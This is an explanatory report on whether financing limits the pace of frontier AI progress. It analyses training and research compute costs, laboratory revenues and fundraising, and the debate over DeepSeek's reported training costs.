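# Capital and revenue as limits on the pace of frontier AI development

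## The argument that money limits the pace of AI

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the best available when its developer releases it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build such models, and each new generation of clearly more capable models has usually taken several times more computing than the one before. One argument holds that, because of this expense, AI can progress no faster than customers and investors are willing to pay for. If the argument is sound, it counts against the most dramatic forecasts, in which machines take over AI research and improve themselves within months.

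### Making and paying for a frontier model

The main input to AI development is compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. A laboratory uses much of its compute for research. Its staff train many trial models to test ideas about design, data and training methods, and discard most of the results. They then carry out a final training run, which produces the model the company releases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI that final runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not produce a public product.

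Running a trained model, which is called inference, also takes compute, and a company pays for it every time a customer sends a request. Only the revenue left after serving customers can go towards the next model.

The money comes from customers, investors and sometimes governments. Customers pay subscriptions or metered fees. Investors buy shares or lend, and some of them also sell the laboratory its chips and cloud capacity, an arrangement known as vendor financing. Governments can pay directly or through state investment funds. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how the mix can shift. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion against operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), so investors had to cover a gap of about $8 billion. Revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first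 nine months of 2026, according to the company filing cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026).

Customers were by then covering a far larger share of Anthropic's costs, but the company still raised more money from investors. On November 20, 2026, it announced that its first public offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and other technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares privately.

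### Five premises and a conclusion

The forecasts at issue concern what the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a still better one, and the process would repeat. Some economists reserve the term for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Here it has its looser and more common meaning of AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI systems do the research.

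The financial argument against such an explosion, or against a very fast one, has five premises.

1. Each generation of frontier models costs several times more than the last.
2. No cheap route gives the same progress.
3. Laboratories cannot pay the rising cost from their reserves for long.
4. Outside funders pay only if earlier models earn a return, or credibly promise one.
5. Revenue grows at the speed of commercial adoption, which is the speed at which people and firms find uses for AI and agree to pay for it.

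Therefore new generations arrive at a commercial pace, however quickly researchers, human or artificial, could design them.

Two ratios determine whether a laboratory can pay for its next generation of models with what the present one earns. Let *g*, the cost growth factor, be the cost of developing the next generation divided by the cost of developing the present one. Let *m*, the payback ratio, be what a model earns over its life, after serving costs, divided by what it cost to develop. A generation that costs *K* to develop earns *mK*, and its successor costs *gK*. The laboratory can therefore pay for the successor itself if *m* is at least *g*. Otherwise, outsiders must supply (*g* − *m*)*K*, a shortfall that grows by a factor of *g* with every generation.

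Suppose each model costs four times as much as the last and earns back twice its own cost. A first model costing $1 billion returns $2 billion, and its successor costs $4 billion, so the laboratory has to raise the remaining $2 billion. The next shortfall is $8 billion, and the one after that is $32 billion. Every model is profitable, but the laboratory still has to raise four times as much from investors each round. It also has to pay for each successor before the current model has finished earning, which increases the amount it needs to raise at the time.

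### From a clever program to an expensive one

Good's reasoning left out all of this. He treated designing machines as one more intellectual activity, so the only scarce input was intelligence, which the machine itself supplied. A later model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff makes the same omission. As Ord (2026) retells it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, computers double in speed every two years. Once AI researchers run on those computers and do the work of improving them, the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and after four years in total the speed is infinite. The model doesn't include the cost of building chip factories, but Ord points out that real progress in chips has needed growing amounts of capital as well as labor.

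All current frontier models use deep learning, in which a neural network acquires its abilities from data through enormous amounts of calculation, so developers buy a large part of a model's capability with compute. Good ideas also cost money to find, since researchers have to test them in training experiments. If a small team could instead write an AI as a program that ran on ordinary computers, wages would be most of the cost, and a few patient backers could fund the project to completion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training a model. On that split, an AI that did all the researchers' work for free would still leave about two-thirds of the cost, and it would need compute of its own to run.

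Deep learning also lets laboratories earn revenue during development, whereas a secret project to write a thinking program would earn nothing until it succeeded. A laboratory that trains a series of ever larger models can sell each one and use the revenue to meet the costs that the argument relies on.

### Where the premises are open to dispute

The first premise rests on a long trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Dollar costs have risen more slowly, because compute gets cheaper, but still steeply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at roughly $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

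More of the disagreement concerns the second premise. Algorithmic efficiency has improved very quickly, meaning that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability has fallen. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the basic language-prediction performance of GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This makes an old level of capability much cheaper to reach, but the premise concerns new levels. Frontier laboratories have so far used the savings, along with much more compute, to build stronger models. The same paper also discusses evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that efficiency has improved faster at large scale (about 2.5 times a year) than at small scale (about 1.5 times). If so, some of the savings are available only to developers that have already paid for large-scale computing.

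The third premise depends heavily on the words "for long". Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). By the end of September its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, came to about $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion fell due within twelve months, Asianet Newsable reports. The June reserves would cover that first year almost twice over, before wages and other costs, but would fall far short of the remaining $830 billion. The premise therefore holds over several years but not over one. This makes it a weak argument against an explosion lasting a few months, since a laboratory could fund itself for that long with money it had already raised.

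The fourth premise depends heavily on the phrase "credibly promise." Cunningham and colleagues describe laboratory budgets as financed largely by investor expectations and less by current revenue. Expectations can far exceed sales. If investors came to believe that an intelligence explosion was near, they might pay for it in advance, which would loosen the limit just when it was supposed to bind. Governments are another exception, since a state that wants a model for its security need not seek a commercial return.

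The fifth premise concerns adoption, which is slow in many places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that average consumer trust in AI is low and that many businesses struggle to put it to use. Yet Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was almost thirteen times that of the same period a year earlier, which shows that "a commercial pace" can be fast. One company growing from a small base proves little about the whole market, and Anthropic itself has told investors to expect slower growth.

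### Strong and weak versions

The argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the need for capital prevents an intelligence explosion. In the weak version, it delays one or spreads it over a longer period, and slows ordinary progress too.

The weak version of the argument appears often in print, usually as a conditional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply cut their spending on scaling if it fails to produce revenue, which would create a "potential ceiling on capability progress". But the report expects capabilities to keep improving after such a cut, with more of the gains coming from better algorithms, so the ceiling would not stop progress entirely. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a technical paper on the gap between the best-funded models and cheaper ones, says that continued exponential growth in compute depends on revenue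 growing fast enough to justify it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that how long scaling stays affordable depends on the economic returns from AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues add that, if compute scaling remains important, even minor obstacles to deploying models will slow revenue and therefore further scaling.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia and a co-author of that last paper, comes closer to the strong version. His forthcoming *Running out of GDP* argues, as his co-authors summarize it, that productivity may grow too slowly to support continued investment in AI research. Investors' willingness to spend cannot remove this limit, because it is set by the size of the economy. Spending that began at 1 percent of GDP and tripled every year would exceed GDP during the fifth year unless output had grown enormously. The paper's subtitle, *Straight lines to long timelines*,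 suggests that this limit would delay advanced AI rather than prevent it.

Money can also speed up AI progress, and Cunningham and colleagues model this effect. More capable AI raises revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute makes AI more capable. Whether this loop accelerates by itself depends on two elasticities. The first is the percentage change in revenue that follows a 1 percent change in capability, and the second is the percentage change in capability that follows a 1 percent change in training compute and data. If their product is greater than one, and spending on compute and data keeps pace with revenue, each cycle raises the growth rate and progress accelerates even if research does not speed up. Cunningham and colleagues leave measuring this condition to future work, but they expect economic loops to run more slowly than the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms.

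That difference in speed separates the two versions of the argument. If AI systems could keep improving algorithms on the chips a laboratory already has, capital would affect when the laboratory reached that point but would have much less influence on what followed. The strong version holds only if each round of better algorithms requires bigger experiments and training runs, so that the slow loop keeps delaying the fast one.

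Even a compulsory wait between rounds of self-improvement would not by itself rule out explosive growth. Ord proves that if the time each round takes, which he calls the generation time, can never fall below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date. It can still grow faster than any exponential if the gain from each round increases quickly enough. The same reasoning applies if the minimum comes from finance, for example if each model must spend a year earning the money for its successor. To rule out explosive growth, a defender of the strong version has to show that limited budgets restrict the size of each step as well as the number of steps.

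## What one generation of models costs

People use "the cost of a model" to mean four different amounts. OpenAI's spending around GPT-4.5, a large model it released in early 2025, shows how much they differ.

| Sum | What it covers | OpenAI around GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Use of the chips during the run that produced the released model | about $0.4 billion |
| Price of the cluster | Buying those chips, with their servers and networking | about $3.6 billion |
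| A year's research compute | All experiments, training runs and internal use in 2024 | about $5 billion |
| Compute commitments | Future capacity that the company has promised to pay for | about $50 billion for 2026 alone |

OpenAI has not published the cost of the run or the cluster. Drawing partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric mean of the endpoints of each range gives about 63,000 chips running for 122 days at $2.12 an hour, or $390 million. Buying 63,000 chips would have cost about $1.8 billion at the 2024 price of $28,000 each that Epoch AI uses. Servers and networking would roughly double that, if the ratios that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues,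 2024) reports for earlier chips also apply to the H100.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports the $50 billion commitment, which covers one year. Contracts that run for many years have far larger totals, such as Anthropic's $900.9 billion.

The relevant cost depends on who is paying. OpenAI owned very little of its compute in 2024, so Microsoft paid for the cluster and OpenAI rented it. Even when a laboratory rents, someone has to supply the capital. A data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment takes about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The relevant cost for judging whether revenue can pay for the next generation, though, is research compute plus research staff wages, because a laboratory has to spend that money whether or not a particular run succeeds.

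### The trend up to 2023

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. A chip still works after a run ends, so they charged each run only with the value its chips lost in the meantime, a method known as amortization. They assumed that a chip loses about 28 percent of its value a year as newer chips offer more computing for the money. In simplified form,

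amortized cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the continuous rate that produces a 28 percent annual fall. A three-month run therefore bears about 8 percent of the value of its cluster. The researchers then added the cost of electricity.

By this method, the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, while the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a comparison that uses one measure for GPT-4 and the other for a rival model will be off by a factor of twenty.

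The amortized cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, Cottier and colleagues repeated the estimate using cloud rental prices. Individual costs were about twice as high, but the growth rate was similar, at 2.5-fold a year. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices they had to estimate, raised the growth rate to about 3-fold a year.

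Chips accounted for 44 percent of the cost of a final training run on average, other server parts for 29 percent, networking for 17 percent and energy for 9 percent. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), the researchers also estimated the total cost of development, including experiments and staff. Research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of that total, hardware 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. Much of the staff cost was pay in company stock, which uses no cash. Without it, the staff share drops to a third or less, so compute makes up a larger share of a laboratory's cash spending on development than of the total cost.

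If training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train, compared with the roughly $310 million the trend implied for that date. It reaches the $490 million figure both from rental prices and from depreciation plus power. No costlier run has entered the public record since. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database by July 2026 had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, while the trend implied about eighteen times. The shortfall may reflect secrecy more than restraint in spending, since the database can only include runs that someone has been able to estimate.

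### Experiments and unreleased models

The estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September and journalists later saw. The documents put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion as one year's share of research compute costs that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two and counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024, for a total of $5 billion on research and training. If it meant four, the total would be $7 billion.

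Epoch AI compared this with the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the video model Sora Turbo and an early version of the reasoning model o3. Those runs cost about $500 million, or roughly 10 percent of the total, and most of that was for GPT-4.5. OpenAI spent the other 90 percent on smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, basic research and models it never released. The split is approximate, partly because the documents contained projections for the last three months of the year, but no plausible correction would make final runs the larger part.

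Two Chinese developers show the same pattern on much smaller budgets. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with the estimated cost of the models the companies released. Final runs came to 22.6 percent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent over a year and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

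Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. OpenAI's ratio for 2024 was about ten, partly because a year's research compute includes work on later models. Still, a cost figure that covers only the final run, like the roughly $6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, can leave out most of what a developer spent.

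### Deriving the growth in cost

The cost of a training run equals the compute it uses divided by the compute that a dollar buys. The same relation holds for growth rates:

growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, provides the current values. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If both trends continue, a run with five times the compute of today's $500 million run would cost $2.5 billion at today's prices but about $1.68 billion a year from now, roughly 3.4 times the original cost (5 ÷ 1.49). Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, well above the 2.4-fold growth in the 2024 study.

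Neither input is very precise. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for compute growth is 4- to 6-fold a year, and the range for growth in chip performance per dollar is 1.36- to 1.66-fold, so combining the extremes gives cost growth of 2.4- to 4.4-fold. Chips also improve in bursts. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Fivefold annual growth in compute would have raised costs about 4.7-fold a year in the slow period and 2.5-fold in the fast one. A large run is therefore much harder to finance if a laboratory plans it just before a new chip arrives rather than just after.

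These are annual rates, whereas the cost growth factor *g* compares one generation with the next. If costs grow 3.4-fold a year, *g* is about 6 when generations are eighteen months apart and 1.8 when they are six months apart. Releasing models more often makes each increase in cost easier to afford, but it also leaves developers less time to earn the cost of the next model from the current one before payment is due.

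Some of the growth in compute has come from longer training runs, which use more chip-hours without needing a bigger cluster. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. With compute growing fivefold a year, the cluster's computing power has therefore had to grow only about 3.6-fold a year, which means its price has had to grow about 2.4-fold. However, runs of more than about nine months are probably not worth the wait, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. After that, either compute will grow more slowly or the price of the cluster will have to rise as fast as the cost of the run.

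### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the final training run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released only months earlier. This appears to contradict the first premise of the financial argument, that each generation costs several times more than the last.

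Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, developers refine the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Until late 2024, pre-training usually took about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Researchers then found ways to make extra post-training worthwhile, which produced "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. In a round-number illustration from Epoch AI, a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

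OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more specially made training data and more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from rivals. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

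The final training run shrank for GPT-5, but OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The premise that costs rise "several times" is therefore false of GPT-5 if cost means the final run. If cost means research compute, the premise is roughly right about the direction but overstates the size, since the projected increase is only 1.8-fold.

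Later budgets have grown faster. OpenAI's commitment for 2026 is about triple what it spent on compute in 2025, although that includes serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. If a generation lasts a year and wages are left out, a laboratory whose models earned twice their cost could have paid for OpenAI's increase in 2025 but not for Anthropic's a year later.

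A saving like GPT-5's is also hard to repeat. Tripling post-training adds about 2 percent to a run's compute when post-training is a hundredth the size of pre-training, but it doubles the total when the two are equal. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would grow from a hundredth the size of pre-training to equal size in eight months. Post-training was already growing at xAI, which said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

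### Reinforcement learning and the cost of running models

Reinforcement learning also raises the price of each operation, because the model has to generate many attempts at every task, and generating text uses less of a chip's capacity than pre-training does. Denain and Wu calculate the cost of a run by dividing its total operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rental price. For example, a run of 10²⁶ operations might use chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, rented at $2 an hour. If the chips achieve 25 percent of their peak, a plausible figure for pre-training, the run costs about $225 million. At 10 percent, which is more typical of reinforcement learning, it costs about $560 million. The formula for cost growth uses peak chip speed, so it will understate the rise in cost while developers are moving compute from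 pre-training to reinforcement learning.

Finished models can also cost more to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics has fallen five- to tenfold a year, but that much of the progress in top scores came from more expensive models. Customers cover part of the cost of running models, but a laboratory also runs its own models to test them, generate training data and help its staff, which adds to the cost of the next generation.

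OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, has recently been doubling about every month, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI valued this use at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which probably exceed OpenAI's cost of providing it. If agents take over work that a laboratory would otherwise hire people to do, some of the staff costs that Cottier and colleagues measured will become compute costs.

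### What is not known about the models of 2026

The training costs of the leading closed models of 2026 are not known outside the companies. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fivefold annual growth would put a run of July 2026 at 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, but there is no public evidence that anyone carried one out. GPT-6 Astra, which led Epoch AI's index of general capability in September 2026, can't be used to test the prediction about GPT-6 without a figure for its training compute.

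Anthropic's share offering produced better figures for the whole company but none for individual models. The company runs its compute as one pool for training, research and customers, and does not disclose how it decides the split. Even someone with full access to the accounts would have to choose which costs to count. For example, a laboratory may train a large model that it never releases and use it to write training data for a smaller one that it sells. Whether the smaller model's cost includes the larger one's is a matter of convention.

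Final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. If Anthropic's share was between those figures, it spent roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion on final runs in the first half of 2026. That sum would cover every model it trained for release in the period, so it could have paid for a single billion-dollar run or several runs no larger than Grok 4's.

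## DeepSeek and the cost of reaching the frontier

The second premise of the financial argument is that there is no cheap way to make the same progress. The best-known challenge to it came from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American models on many tests, and reported that its training had cost $5.576 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent.

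Many people concluded that capital was no barrier to building frontier models. The idea was still circulating in September 2025, when ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* contrasted R1's reported cost of $294,000 with a 2024 projection by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a new model could cost "upwards of $100 billion".

The conclusion follows only if the figure is accurate and covers what DeepSeek spent to reach its level of capability, and if a similar sum would buy a level that nobody had reached before.

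### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost of the final training run by multiplying the hours the chips spent on it by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The R1 figure is consistent with the same hourly price.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
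| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1: training R1-Zero, a first version | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: training R1 itself | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| R1: producing training data | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made to comply with American export rules, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for V3, and pre-training took less than two months. The rental price of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers and had no rental bill to report. At the H100 price of $28,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $57 million.

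The report explicitly excludes the cost of earlier research and of ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to measure its effect. The calculation also leaves out wages. DeepSeek used outputs from one of its R1-series models to improve V3's reasoning. The 5,000 GPU hours listed for V3's post-training could hardly have included training that model too, since R1-Zero alone took about twenty times as many.

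The reported chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million, close to the reported number, from V3's size and the amount of text it was trained on. A rougher check, which also supports the reported number, starts from the fact that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) that is active on each token (a word or fragment of one). V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported chip-hours, each chip would have had to perform about 343 trillion operations a second, or 35 percent of an H100's standard peak. Neither check is conclusive, because outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens.

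*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, puts R1's cost at $294,000 in a supplement. According to the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 512 chips ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. The total excludes earlier experiments on a smaller model, which used older A100 chips. It also excludes the cost of V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. Together, R1 and V3 cost $5.87 million, so a headline that cites only R1's cost understates the cost of the final training runs alone by a factor of twenty.

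### DeepSeek's total spending

The most cited outside estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. If the chip count is right, V3's final run took about 0.6 percent of the chip-hours the fleet could supply in a year.

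The estimate has several weaknesses. SemiAnalysis refers readers to its own commercial model for details of the chip count, which makes the count hard to check. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, which uses some of them for trading. Only about 20,000 of the 50,000 are H100s or H800s, and the H20 is less efficient for training. DeepSeek will also use the chips for years and for many models, so comparing $1.6 billion with $5.6 million repeats the error of comparing the price of a cluster with the cost of one run.

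Later evidence also went against one of the firm's inferences. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had deliberately left R1's compute out of its January paper because the figure would show that the company had more chips than people supposed. The figure DeepSeek published in September was about 5 percent of V3's. DeepSeek could have understated it, but no public evidence shows that it did.

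Outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Much of that range probably comes from differences in how much research and hardware spending each estimate counts toward V3. SemiAnalysis was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Even if the true figure were half that, a newcomer would need far more than $6 million to do the same, though still much less than the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 alone.

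### How V3 saved compute

DeepSeek did save on V3's final training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performs about as well as V3 or worse, took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. That is eleven times as many chip-hours as V3 took.

A design called mixture of experts accounts for most of the difference. It divides much of the model into many small networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion, which is also about eleven times as many. The router may send too many tokens to a few experts, overloading some chips while others sit idle. Earlier methods evened out the load by adding a penalty to the training objective, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers gave each expert an adjustable bonus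 in the router's scoring. After every training step, the software lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones, and scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they calculated. The scheduling was especially useful on H800s because their connections are slow. Another technique, multi-head latent attention, shrinks what the model stores about the text it is working on by about 93 percent, which makes the finished model much cheaper to run. According to Patel and colleagues, it took a whole team several months to develop. DeepSeek's cost figure excludes this earlier research.

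### Amodei's reply

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what the existing cost trend predicted. His company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model trained nine to twelve months earlier, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so V3's cost should be compared with tens of millions of dollars rather than billions. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, which would make an equally good model three to four times cheaper by the time of V3. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models by an amount equivalent to another factor of two in cost. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

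The result depends on Sonnet's exact cost, which Amodei didn't give, and on his own estimate that V3 was worse by a factor of two. Readers can't check either number. If Sonnet cost $40 million, V3 was about seven times cheaper, which is on trend if V3 was worse by a factor of two. If the two models were equally good, the trend predicted a saving of at most fourfold, and DeepSeek was well ahead of it. If Sonnet cost $20 million, V3 was 3.6 times cheaper and on trend either way.

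He also had a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and raises money on the expectation that frontier models will stay expensive and valuable. The essay's main purpose was to defend American export controls on chips, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Still, V3's own technical report supports his distinction between the cost of one training run and a company's whole research budget.

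Amodei's most important claim for the financial argument is that better models are so valuable that developers put every gain in efficiency into training a stronger model for the same money or more. A technique that halves costs lets a company with $1 billion build what would previously have taken $2 billion. This would explain why the cost of a fixed capability has fallen for years while the budgets of frontier laboratories have risen.

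He also warned that R1 was cheap partly because of when DeepSeek built it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for large gains. Several companies could afford that, but he expected fewer to be able to compete as spending on this stage rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) instead attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to the controls themselves, saying they pushed Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips. Amodei denied that this was the main cause. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* recounts that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. On his account, DeepSeek spent little on V3 more because it could buy few chips than because it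 needed little money.

### Going first and following

A laboratory that develops a new method pays for the attempts that fail as well as the one that works. A follower already knows that the goal is possible and often roughly how to reach it. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, several other companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates the total training compute of DeepSeek's R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

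If followers could copy everything, they would pay only for final training runs. That would have cut OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute by about 90 percent. The accounts of two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, don't show savings on that scale. Both still spent most of their research compute budgets on experiments and other work, though they may have been trying to find new methods as well as copy old ones.

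Epoch AI concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency, though it calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a large breakthrough. These laboratories would have to gain more from each new idea than the leaders do, because a technique that helps everyone equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged. Scarce compute may push them to try risky designs that could save a lot of compute, as it arguably did at DeepSeek. But the leaders can test more ideas, pay researchers more and copy whatever the followers publish.

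### Training on other models' outputs

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate many answers collected from a stronger one, does favor followers. It needs surprisingly little data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

The American companies object to distillation because it gives a competitor some of what they paid for. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, in breach of OpenAI's terms of service. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Google has complained that someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East. These accusations come from interested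 parties, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of one model's ability came from another.

R1-Zero is DeepSeek's best evidence that its reasoning methods work without a teacher model. Guo and colleagues started from V3's pre-trained base, skipped the usual training on worked examples, and rewarded the model only for correct final answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The experiment shows that trial and error can produce this kind of reasoning, but it doesn't establish where V3's training data came from.

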